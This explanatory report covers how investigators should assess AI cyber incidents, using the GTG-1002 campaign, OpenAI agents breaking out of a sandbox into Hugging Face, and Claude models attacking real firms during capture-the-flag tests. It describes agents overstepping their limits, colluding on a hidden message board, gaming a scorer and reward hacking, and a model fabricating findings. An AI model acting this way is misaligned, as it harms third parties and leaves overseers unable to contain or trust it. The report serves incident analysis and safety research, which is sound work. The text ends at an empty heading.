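# What a Rigorous Report on an AI Incident Should Establish

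## What an AI incident report has to answer

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused or contributed to harm. AI developers, victims, journalists and volunteer databases all publish accounts of these incidents. Several of the best-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve break-ins to computer systems, and people tend to summarize each one as AI carrying out a cyberattack.

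A headline saying that an AI carried out a cyberattack can describe very different events. In November 2025, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the AI company Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. People had picked the victims and used Anthropic's model, Claude, to do the work. Eight months later, Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI models had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, without anyone sending them there. The same headline could also describe a model that got into a dummy server in a laboratory once in two hundred tries, or one that wrote a single script for a gang that did everything else by hand. A reader cannot tell from the headline alone whether anyone lost anything or whether the AI made much difference.

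### Incident, hazard and near miss

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has proposed a set of definitions for governments to share. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
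- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property, so a theft of company data can qualify as an incident even if nobody is hurt. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard.

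The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts some near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A near miss qualifies only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. The database's editors count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. By that rule, they would normally exclude an intrusion stopped by the AI developer's own filter but could include one stopped by an alert administrator at the target. Under the OECD's scheme, both would be hazards.

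Two counts of "AI incidents" can differ without any disagreement about the facts, because they may use different definitions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found no standard definition across the public repositories they examined. One repository listed scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, which they judged to fall outside an earlier wording of the OECD's definition.

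The word "alleged" also matters, because the AI Incident Database records public allegations without ruling on each one. For the AI's role, its editors require only that the specific harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system. The AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. That standard is sensible for an archive, but it leaves open how much the AI contributed to the harm.

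### Misuse, and harm that nobody ordered

Both definitions cover deliberate misuse as well as failures. A report has to separate the two because the remedies differ. A developer can respond to misuse by banning accounts and screening requests more strictly. If a model does harm that no person asked for, the developer has to examine how it trained the model and what it gave the model access to.

The 2025 campaign was misuse. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators entered the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. Similar operations have followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations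 and fraud.

Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Calling such actions unprompted still needs some care. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and so were the Claude models whose break-ins Anthropic disclosed the same summer. People had told all of them to attack something, but no one had ordered an attack on a real company's systems.

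False statements in the prompt occur on both sides of this line. The operators of 2025 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company's own test prompts told Claude it had no internet access when it did. The operators lied and Anthropic made a mistake, but in both cases Claude started from a wrong description of its situation.

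Some events fit neither label neatly. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) will read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites testers who got sensitive user information out of Microsoft's 365 Copilot through an email. Someone other than the user intended that result. A report on such a case should state who, if anyone, acted intentionally and which act they intended.

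### Eight questions

The headline breaks down into eight questions, and an answer to one rarely settles another.

| Question | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do, under stated conditions and with stated resources? |
| Preconditions | Which facts about the system, task or surroundings made the incident possible, or more likely? |
| Frequency | How often does the system act this way when conditions allow it (its propensity)? |
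| Reproducibility | Can outsiders check the record and produce the behaviour again? |
| Monitoring latency | How long from the harmful act to the first signal, to its correct interpretation, and to containment? |
| Safeguards | Which protective measures were switched on, and what did each one do? |
| Damage | Who suffered what harm, and how much of it? |
| Counterfactual human capability | What could the same actor, or a comparable person, have achieved without the AI, using other available tools? |

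METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, drew up its own list after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. It also wants to know whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The list overlaps heavily with the table on preconditions and safeguards, and goes deeper on causes in training. The summary leaves out damage, latency and the human alternative, which a victim would probably ask about first. The omission is understandable, since METR studies how models behave.

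In two hypothetical incidents, the same model finds a known weakness in a web application, gets in without help and copies records from the database behind it. Both incidents show the same capability, but the answers to a report's other questions could still differ widely.

In the first incident, a fraudster with an ordinary paid account uses the model to attack a dental clinic. The attack depends on the fraudster's cover story and on a server that the clinic forgot to update. The model refuses thirty-nine requests and complies with the fortieth. The developer's filter is on but misses the request. The fraudster then deletes the logs, so nobody can check or repeat the run. The clinic learns of the theft eleven weeks later, when the records of nine thousand patients appear for sale. The fraudster cannot program and would have had to hire somebody without the model's help.

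In the second, engineers are testing the model on a mock network that is connected to the internet because of a wrong setting. The task can't be solved inside the mock network, and the model breaks into a real shop's database. When the engineers re-run the recorded session forty times, the model breaks in thirty times, and outside investigators with the full record get about the same result. The filter was disabled for the test, but a separate alarm went off after six minutes. An engineer understood the alarm within half an hour and cut the connection ten minutes later. The model had copied twelve rows, which the engineers deleted. Any of the engineers could have done the same break-in by hand in an afternoon.

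The same headline could describe both incidents. The clinic's patients have much more reason to complain than the shop's customers. But anyone deciding whether to let this model work unattended should probably worry more about the shop incident, because a rate of thirty in forty means the behavior is a regular pattern.

### The terms of the evidence

A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise is a security test in which the player must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In Anthropic's version, the model is given a fictional scenario and can choose its own method. A record full of attack commands is therefore expected, and an incident report has to establish whether the machine the model attacked was part of the exercise.

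Developers usually run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that they mean to isolate from other systems, though they may deliberately allow some connections. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company let models in some of them fetch software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet.

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, block or detect harmful use or behaviour. Examples include network isolation, programs called classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and monitors that watch what the model does. Developers turn some safeguards off for capability tests, since blocks and refusals would hide what the model can do, but they don't always turn off the same ones. OpenAI (2026) ran its models without the usual classifiers and reduced the models' tendency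 to refuse cyber requests. Anthropic removed classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. Stating only that safeguards were off would leave out this difference.

The main record of what a model did is the transcript, which holds the inputs, actions and results of one run, along with the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the chain of thought, because reporting is voluntary and the text may be sensitive. The chain of thought is also easy to overinterpret. In July 2026, Anthropic judged from Claude's chain of thought that the model had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In an assessment that September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. By then its researchers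 had also tried resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with one thing changed, to see how often it acts the same way.

Defenders at other organisations need indicators of compromise, because a transcript is harder to apply to their own systems. An indicator is a concrete trace of an intrusion that they can search for, such as a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). After one of the Claude incidents, Anthropic passed indicators to the team behind PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

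### Three cases

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored, while MITRE, which lists the campaign in its public catalogue, more cautiously describes a "likely China nexus" actor. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a handful. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data, while the operators supervised and approved the main steps. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

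The Hugging Face incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking skill, on models with reduced safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped the sandbox on 8 July through a flaw in the package service. They had found a way to leave each other messages, and they searched for the test's solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own.

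The four Claude incidents were separate events, all in CTF exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, had built and that a misconfiguration had left open to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic disclosed these three on 30 July 2026. In the fourth, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Infosecurity Magazine dates that disclosure to 9 September. Anthropic at first called the July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. In September it changed that diagnosis and described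 the models' behaviour as misaligned. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further episode with Mythos 5 on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this episode is not one of the four because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

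## Capability and the AI's share of the work

A claim about capability has to include the conditions and resources involved, which "the model can hack companies" does not. The evidence offered for such a claim often shows only how frequently the model misbehaves, how it scored on a test, or how one attack turned out.

### Propensity, test scores and results

A model's propensity to do something can change a great deal while its capability stays much the same. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the system prompt and harness from its products. (A harness is the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls.) The model could presumably still do the same things.

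Anthropic found a smaller gap between models in a simulated copy of one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is unlikely to reflect a loss of hacking skill in the newer models.

Test scores can overstate or understate an AI's capability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI's agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could then produce the right flag for any task without breaking into the target. They looked for a better approach because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned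 a perfect score by submitting the flags. Working out the flags took skill, but not the skill the test was meant to measure. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks were cases of cheating.

A score can understate capability if some tasks have no solution. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. If all 198 are impossible, a model that honestly solved every other task would score about 78 percent. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That estimate may be too high, but if it is right, models have produced correct answers to at least seventy of those tasks by some other route.

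The result of an attack also depends on how well the target is defended. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one company's application. A search that wide is likely to find a poorly defended target. An attack can also succeed technically but fail to achieve its purpose. OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in search of a general way to fool the scorer, but METR found no sign that they ever got one.

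### Why an incident sets only a lower bound

An incident shows that a model can do what it did, at least under those conditions. It doesn't show the limit of the model's capability, because the model may also be able to do much harder things that it had no reason to try, for example because an easier method worked.

An incident establishes a minimum level of AI capability only for the resources used. Each run in the Claude incidents used one copy of the model for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the improvised message board. Some had token budgets (limits on how much text they could generate while reasoning) far above those in the company's products. In GTG-1002, people supplied the targets, the surrounding software and the approvals.

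The Hugging Face incident shows very little about what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do, because that customer would not have the main model, the budgets or as many agents. It shows more about what a well-funded attacker with a comparable model could do. Resources can also affect what agents are inclined to do. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

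A rigorous report also includes failed attempts. One success in a thousand tries supports the claim that a model can occasionally do something. If the report leaves out the other 999, readers will assume that the model can do it on demand.

### A scale of technical difficulty

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its settings that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. Four levels of difficulty cover most of what the cases involve:

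- **Running known tools:** the attacker uses published software, tries weak or leaked passwords, or enters systems that ask for no login.
- **Adapting a known flaw:** the flaw is public, and perhaps an exploit is too, but the attacker has to make it work on a particular machine.
- **Finding a new flaw:** the attacker discovers a mistake that the software's maker doesn't know about, which security researchers call a zero-day.
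- **Chaining several flaws:** the attacker combines flaws so that each one opens the way to the next.

The order is approximate. Chaining well-known weaknesses takes planning and patience, but it may well be easier than finding one new flaw in a carefully checked product.

The Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are at the low end of the capability range. The models reached the internet through a connection that was already open, then got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic says the models did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability.

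Mythos 5's attack was more laborious than difficult. It had several linked steps, but none required a previously unknown flaw. To publish its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address. It thought it needed a phone number to get one, and tried and failed to get money for the number before finding a free email provider that worked. Later it used credentials from a machine that had installed the package to get further into a security company's systems.

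OpenAI's agents used both simple and advanced techniques. They collected credentials that people had left exposed in public. They also found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in OpenAI's package service, exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and combined these with stolen credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. On 19 July, in a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents customised a published exploit for a known flaw. A report that said only "AI found zero-days" would be accurate, but it would leave out how much of the agents' access depended on credentials that people had left exposed.

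GTG-1002 mostly belongs near the bottom. Anthropic reported that the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and that their own development work went into connecting those tools to Claude. Claude did write exploit code for flaws it found in the targets. Whether those flaws count as new depends on the definition. A common mistake in one company's server may be unknown to everyone, including the company, but finding it is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of companies use.

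Later misuse cases showed more capability than the July incidents, so anyone who had judged Claude by those incidents alone would have underestimated it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that set Claude to work continuously on a major security product. The work uncovered several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab. A lone French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, then used the exploit successfully on at least four sites. These cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic ranks below Mythos.

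Anthropic adds that none of these operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. They could still have exploited new flaws, since a new flaw can be of a long-known kind. A report should record the level of each step and whether the model or a person did it. In the WordPress case, for example, Anthropic credits Claude with help on the exploit but doesn't specify who first noticed the flaw.

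### What the "80 to 90 percent" counted

The best-known claim about GTG-1002 is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it. Anthropic's full report made the narrower claim that Claude carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". Tactical work seems to mean hands-on steps such as scanning, breaking in and sorting stolen data. If so, the figure excludes choosing the targets and building the software framework that split each attack into small tasks for Claude.

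Anthropic then put the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". This range and the AI's share of tactical work add up to 100 percent, although tactical work is only part of the total effort. In its shorter summary post, Anthropic wrote that the attackers used AI to perform 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". Soon afterwards, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* that AI agents executed "up to 90% of the attack". Both statements apply nearly the same percentage to the whole attack, which includes much more than tactical work.

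Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. A rate of several requests per second shows that nobody was typing each command, but not what fraction of the work the requests amounted to. Anthropic's summary also initially gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but the error affected part of the evidence for the estimate.

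The full report gives times for two sample operations. Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in either operation was therefore between 86 and 99 percent, depending on which ends of the ranges you pair. That is at least as high as most of the headline range. But the human times include only reviewing findings and giving approval, not anything people did beforehand.

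People did substantial work to prepare the campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system. He said Claude would list what it had found about a target, then wait for a person to review the list before testing for ways in. Anthropic's summary put the human role at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, but even a few quick decisions can determine whom the attackers steal from.

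Anthropic also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, such as by claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting publicly available information as a discovery. If the 80 to 90 percent estimate counts activity, it includes effort that produced nothing. Anthropic wrote that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that people intervened only sporadically. Perhaps the checks were quick, since trying a password takes seconds. Without a count of the checks and of the false results, outsiders can't tell how much of the 80 to 90 percent was useful work.

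### One campaign, three percentages

The AI's measured share of the work can vary widely with the unit chosen, as a hypothetical campaign shows. A small gang spends 60 hours building a framework and 20 hours reviewing results, while its AI agent runs for 80 hours. The agent performs 9,000 of the 10,000 logged actions. Investigators also identify 20 decisions that could have stopped or redirected the campaign, such as which company to attack and what to steal, and find that the gang made 18 of them.

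| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logged actions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Hours worked | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Major decisions | 2 | 18 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, and small changes in the counting rules would change them further, even though the incident stays the same. If the investigators leave out the 60 hours of building, the AI's share of the hours rises from 50% to 80%. If one of the agent's actions was a scan of 90,001 addresses and the investigators count each address separately, the agent's share of actions rises from 90% to 99%.

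Decisions are the hardest to count. The agent chose its next command thousands of times, and an investigator who counted each choice as a decision would get a figure close to the 90% for actions. The 10% figure for decisions depends on a judgement about which choices mattered. That is a reason to publish the list of decisions along with the percentage, so that readers can dispute that judgement.

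### The dispute over the figure

Some researchers doubted that attackers could have got so much out of Claude. In an interview for Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everyone else got flattery and refusals. Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was if only a few attacks succeeded.

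Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out on LinkedIn that readers still didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated or how reliable its output was. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise and saw nothing in the attack that existing tools couldn't do.

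There are still good reasons to take the case seriously. Klein estimated that the same work would have needed a team of about ten people. That figure also comes from Anthropic, but it is more informative than the percentage because it compares the operation with something familiar. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought Claude clearly gave the attackers speed and scale, but she wondered whether that was enough to make hackers prefer it to other kinds of automation.

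By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that some operations had run for hours or days with minimal human input.

Tentler's doubt looks much weaker now. The strongest evidence against it comes from outside Anthropic, in the Hugging Face incident, where agents carried out a multi-day intrusion without human direction. METR examined the records. The incident makes a figure like 80 to 90 percent plausible, but it doesn't confirm the figure for GTG-1002. Easterly's complaint still stands because Anthropic has not published the counts behind its estimate.

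In the September report, Anthropic mostly describes levels of autonomy, which is more useful than a percentage. At the low end, people used Claude as an engineering assistant. Others had it run commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. At the high end, groups of agents attacked several victims at once with little supervision. Across these cases, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning the proceeds into money. Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are separate, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. However, the report sometimes still gives the AI's share of the work without a unit, as when it states that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one data theft.

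### One agent and many

A report should state how many copies of a model took part, since the model's name doesn't show this. Each of the Claude incidents involved one agent working alone. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The capability of such a group is a poor guide to that of any single agent in it.

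METR and its Redwood colleague concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One was learning about the scorer, which an agent can't watch because it shuts down after submitting its answer. Some agents left small programs on the message board that would report to the others once scoring began. Other agents built easier versions of the software they were supposed to attack, and some volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether an easier version would load instead. If the experiment failed, the volunteer would probably have failed its own task. An agent working only for its own score would have little reason to take that risk, but the group could keep whatever the volunteer learned.

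Sharing also saved time. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. About eleven hours after the discovery, a third agent ran its own commands there.

METR qualifies its conclusion by noting that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were without more experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. One agent announced a high-stakes step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their flags, so they warned newcomers not to look at flags that would have earned full marks.

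METR's list of milestones covers the attempts to fool the scorer and the tools that the agents shared, but not the break-in at Hugging Face. METR considers the message board critical to that attack as well, but OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of its internal model. It is still unclear whether a single agent could have carried out the attack, given enough time.

The natural test would be to give one agent the same starting point and total token budget as the group and see how far it got. If it did as well as the group, the number of agents would have mattered mainly for speed. METR couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and OpenAI's own researchers had no access either.

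## The preconditions of an incident

A precondition is a fact about the system, the task or the surroundings that made an incident possible or more likely. It is a necessary condition if the incident could not have happened without it, and a contributing condition if it only made the incident more likely. A trigger is the event that sets off the harmful act once the other conditions are in place.

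One of the Claude incidents shows the difference between a necessary condition and a trigger. Anthropic reports that its internal research model spent roughly 470 actions working on its CTF exercise as intended, although a route to the internet was open. Then the evaluation environment automatically shut down the target machine at its 24-hour limit. The model went looking for the missing target and eventually broke into an unrelated company's systems. The open route was necessary for the break-in, and the shutdown triggered it. The prompt set no limits on where the model could search, which probably contributed, but the model might have ignored such limits and broken in anyway.

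Whether a condition counts as necessary depends on how broadly you describe the incident. This break-in needed a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, but AI models can attack real companies without one, since OpenAI's agents forced their own way out of a sandbox. A report should say which event a condition was necessary for. It can leave out necessary conditions that nobody would think of changing, such as the electricity supply.

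### Who could have changed what

Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors, such as training data, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as an unavailable tool or a malicious web page, trigger the failure. Cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, are the most immediate causes. The scheme draws on aviation, where a standard classification of accident causes includes a level called "preconditions for unsafe acts".

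For break-ins it helps to sort the preconditions by who could have changed them, which gives four groups:

- the model, including how its developer trained it;
- the task and the prompt;
- the surroundings, such as the network and any safeguards outside the model;
- the victim's weaknesses.

Some facts are hard to classify as part of the model or part of its surroundings. OpenAI changed its models to make them less likely to refuse cyber requests, while Anthropic switched off Claude's classifiers, which are part of the surroundings, and left the model unchanged. Ezell and colleagues have the same difficulty with their own categories, and they advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a fix.

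### The Claude incidents

Four conditions were present in every Claude incident. The cyber safeguards were off, and a mistake had left Claude with internet access. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, and it did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

The open connection was clearly necessary, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. It is harder to judge whether the false statement about internet access was also necessary. It may have misled Mythos 5 and the internal research model, which both reasoned that they were inside a simulated internet. It explains much less about the other two models. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Both treated the systems they attacked as part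 of the exercise, which a model can do whether or not it thinks the internet is real.

The tasks also differed in ways that mattered:

- **Internal research model:** the target disappeared when its time ran out.
- **Opus 4.6:** the model made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times.
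- **Opus 4.7:** the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target. The September assessment describes about 1,800 actions against that target without finding the flag, so the target may have been too hard rather than out of reach.
- **Mythos 5:** a document in the exercise said that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package, which did not yet exist on the public registry. Publishing a malicious package under that name was a plausible solution, and Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended it.

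The victims' weaknesses were mostly ordinary. One company had left credentials on an exposed debugging page. A security vendor's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware, leaked its own credentials to the package from Mythos 5. Each break-in depended on its weakness, but if that weakness had been fixed, the model might just have moved to another target.

Mythos 5 also had a precondition in its training. Anthropic trained two versions. One included some early training tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other left those tasks out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

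A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic's researchers resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the original run, using a wider set of these tasks. They then scored the retrained model for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

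### Unsolvable tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI names impossible tasks as one of the main conditions behind the Hugging Face incident. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

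METR reached a similar conclusion from its own reading of the records. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, in which nobody could exploit the target software through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include impossible tasks. It can be difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so a benchmark can include broken tasks without its developers knowing.

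Agents with more room to reason joined the board more often, but this is difficult to separate from the effect of impossible tasks. An agent that can't solve its task may keep going until its budget runs out, so it has more time to find the board than one that submits an answer and stops. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to vary the budget and the solvability of the tasks independently.

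Blocked tasks had caused trouble two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It tried and failed to get outside access through OpenAI's package service. On 12 May, another agent could not reach a protein database it needed, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and these notes became the first message board.

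In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service and stopped giving new research agents the shared credentials that had let them write to it. Agents had a new board running by 8 July, two days after the rebuilt service came online. They put their messages in folder names instead of files. The change accidentally tested one suspected precondition. It showed that agents did not need the shared credentials to run a board, because leaving traces that other agents could see was enough.

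Impossible tasks can also change the model. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI says the model got a positive reward in cases like this, which can reinforce the behaviour. Probing of this kind increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident. So when the model was given an impossible task in July, it had probably already learned from earlier ones that breaking the rules could be rewarded.

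The remaining conditions were the reduced safeguards and flawed package service at OpenAI, and the weaknesses at Hugging Face, where one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset.

### Testing a suspected precondition

A list of the conditions present during an incident is weaker evidence than a demonstration of which ones made a difference. To test a condition, investigators can change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this by resampling from edited versions of the recorded runs. This method is limited because the model's earlier misbehaviour stays in the record and may encourage more of it.

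The researchers wanted to know whether Opus 4.7 attacked because it didn't realise the company was real or because it assumed it had permission. They added a domain registration record showing a business several years old, which made the target look more real. In a separate set of replays, they added a notice to the target's own output saying access was not permitted. In another, they added a more forceful prohibition from the operator.

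| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Signs that the company was real | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice denying access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, since the model had already called the site real. Signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but it raised ownership or authorisation on its own in only 1.5% of replays. The assumption that it had permission therefore looks like an important precondition, and better evidence that the target was real would not have removed that assumption.

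The last two rows are harder to compare with each other because the operator's message was more forceful than the notice and also came from a different source. The experiment doesn't show which difference stopped the remaining attacks. The 0% result also doesn't prove that the model would never attack after such a message. If each row had 48 replays, which would fit the percentages, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

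Anthropic tested whether the lack of a way out mattered for the internal research model. The researchers changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task with a command if it believed a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It would have to give a valid reason and would face no penalty. When they replayed the run from the moment the model found its target down, it gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed it from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet around it was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

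The option to quit evidently worked much better before the model had started looking for another way to finish. The new instructions combined a command, a permission and a promise of no penalty, and any one of these may account for most of the effect. The fourth incident suggests that the command matters, because Opus 4.6 was willing to quit but had no working way to do so.

A reminder of its scope often made Mythos 5 stop, but the effect weakened over the next few turns. The reminder said that only the systems named in the task were in scope and told the model not to interact with any others. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came immediately before its next turn, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 55% when there was one turn in between, 45% with two, and 40% with three.

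This casts some doubt on Anthropic's July claim that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. The whole Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so the model would soon have been many actions past any instruction in the opening prompt. The claim could still be right, because the reminders came when the model was already pursuing its plan, and a rule at the start might have kept it from forming the plan. But in the simulated copy of the incident, where Mythos 5 usually took severely harmful actions, the task did state a scope, and its only solution lay outside that scope. A clear scope is probably worth having, but it isn't a reliable defence when the task can't be solved within it.

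Investigators can also test preconditions that lie in the model. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack around a task with no honest solution, and gave it to eight of its production models. None attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. In the simulation, then, a task with no honest solution was not enough on its own to produce the attack.

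### When the internet was open on purpose

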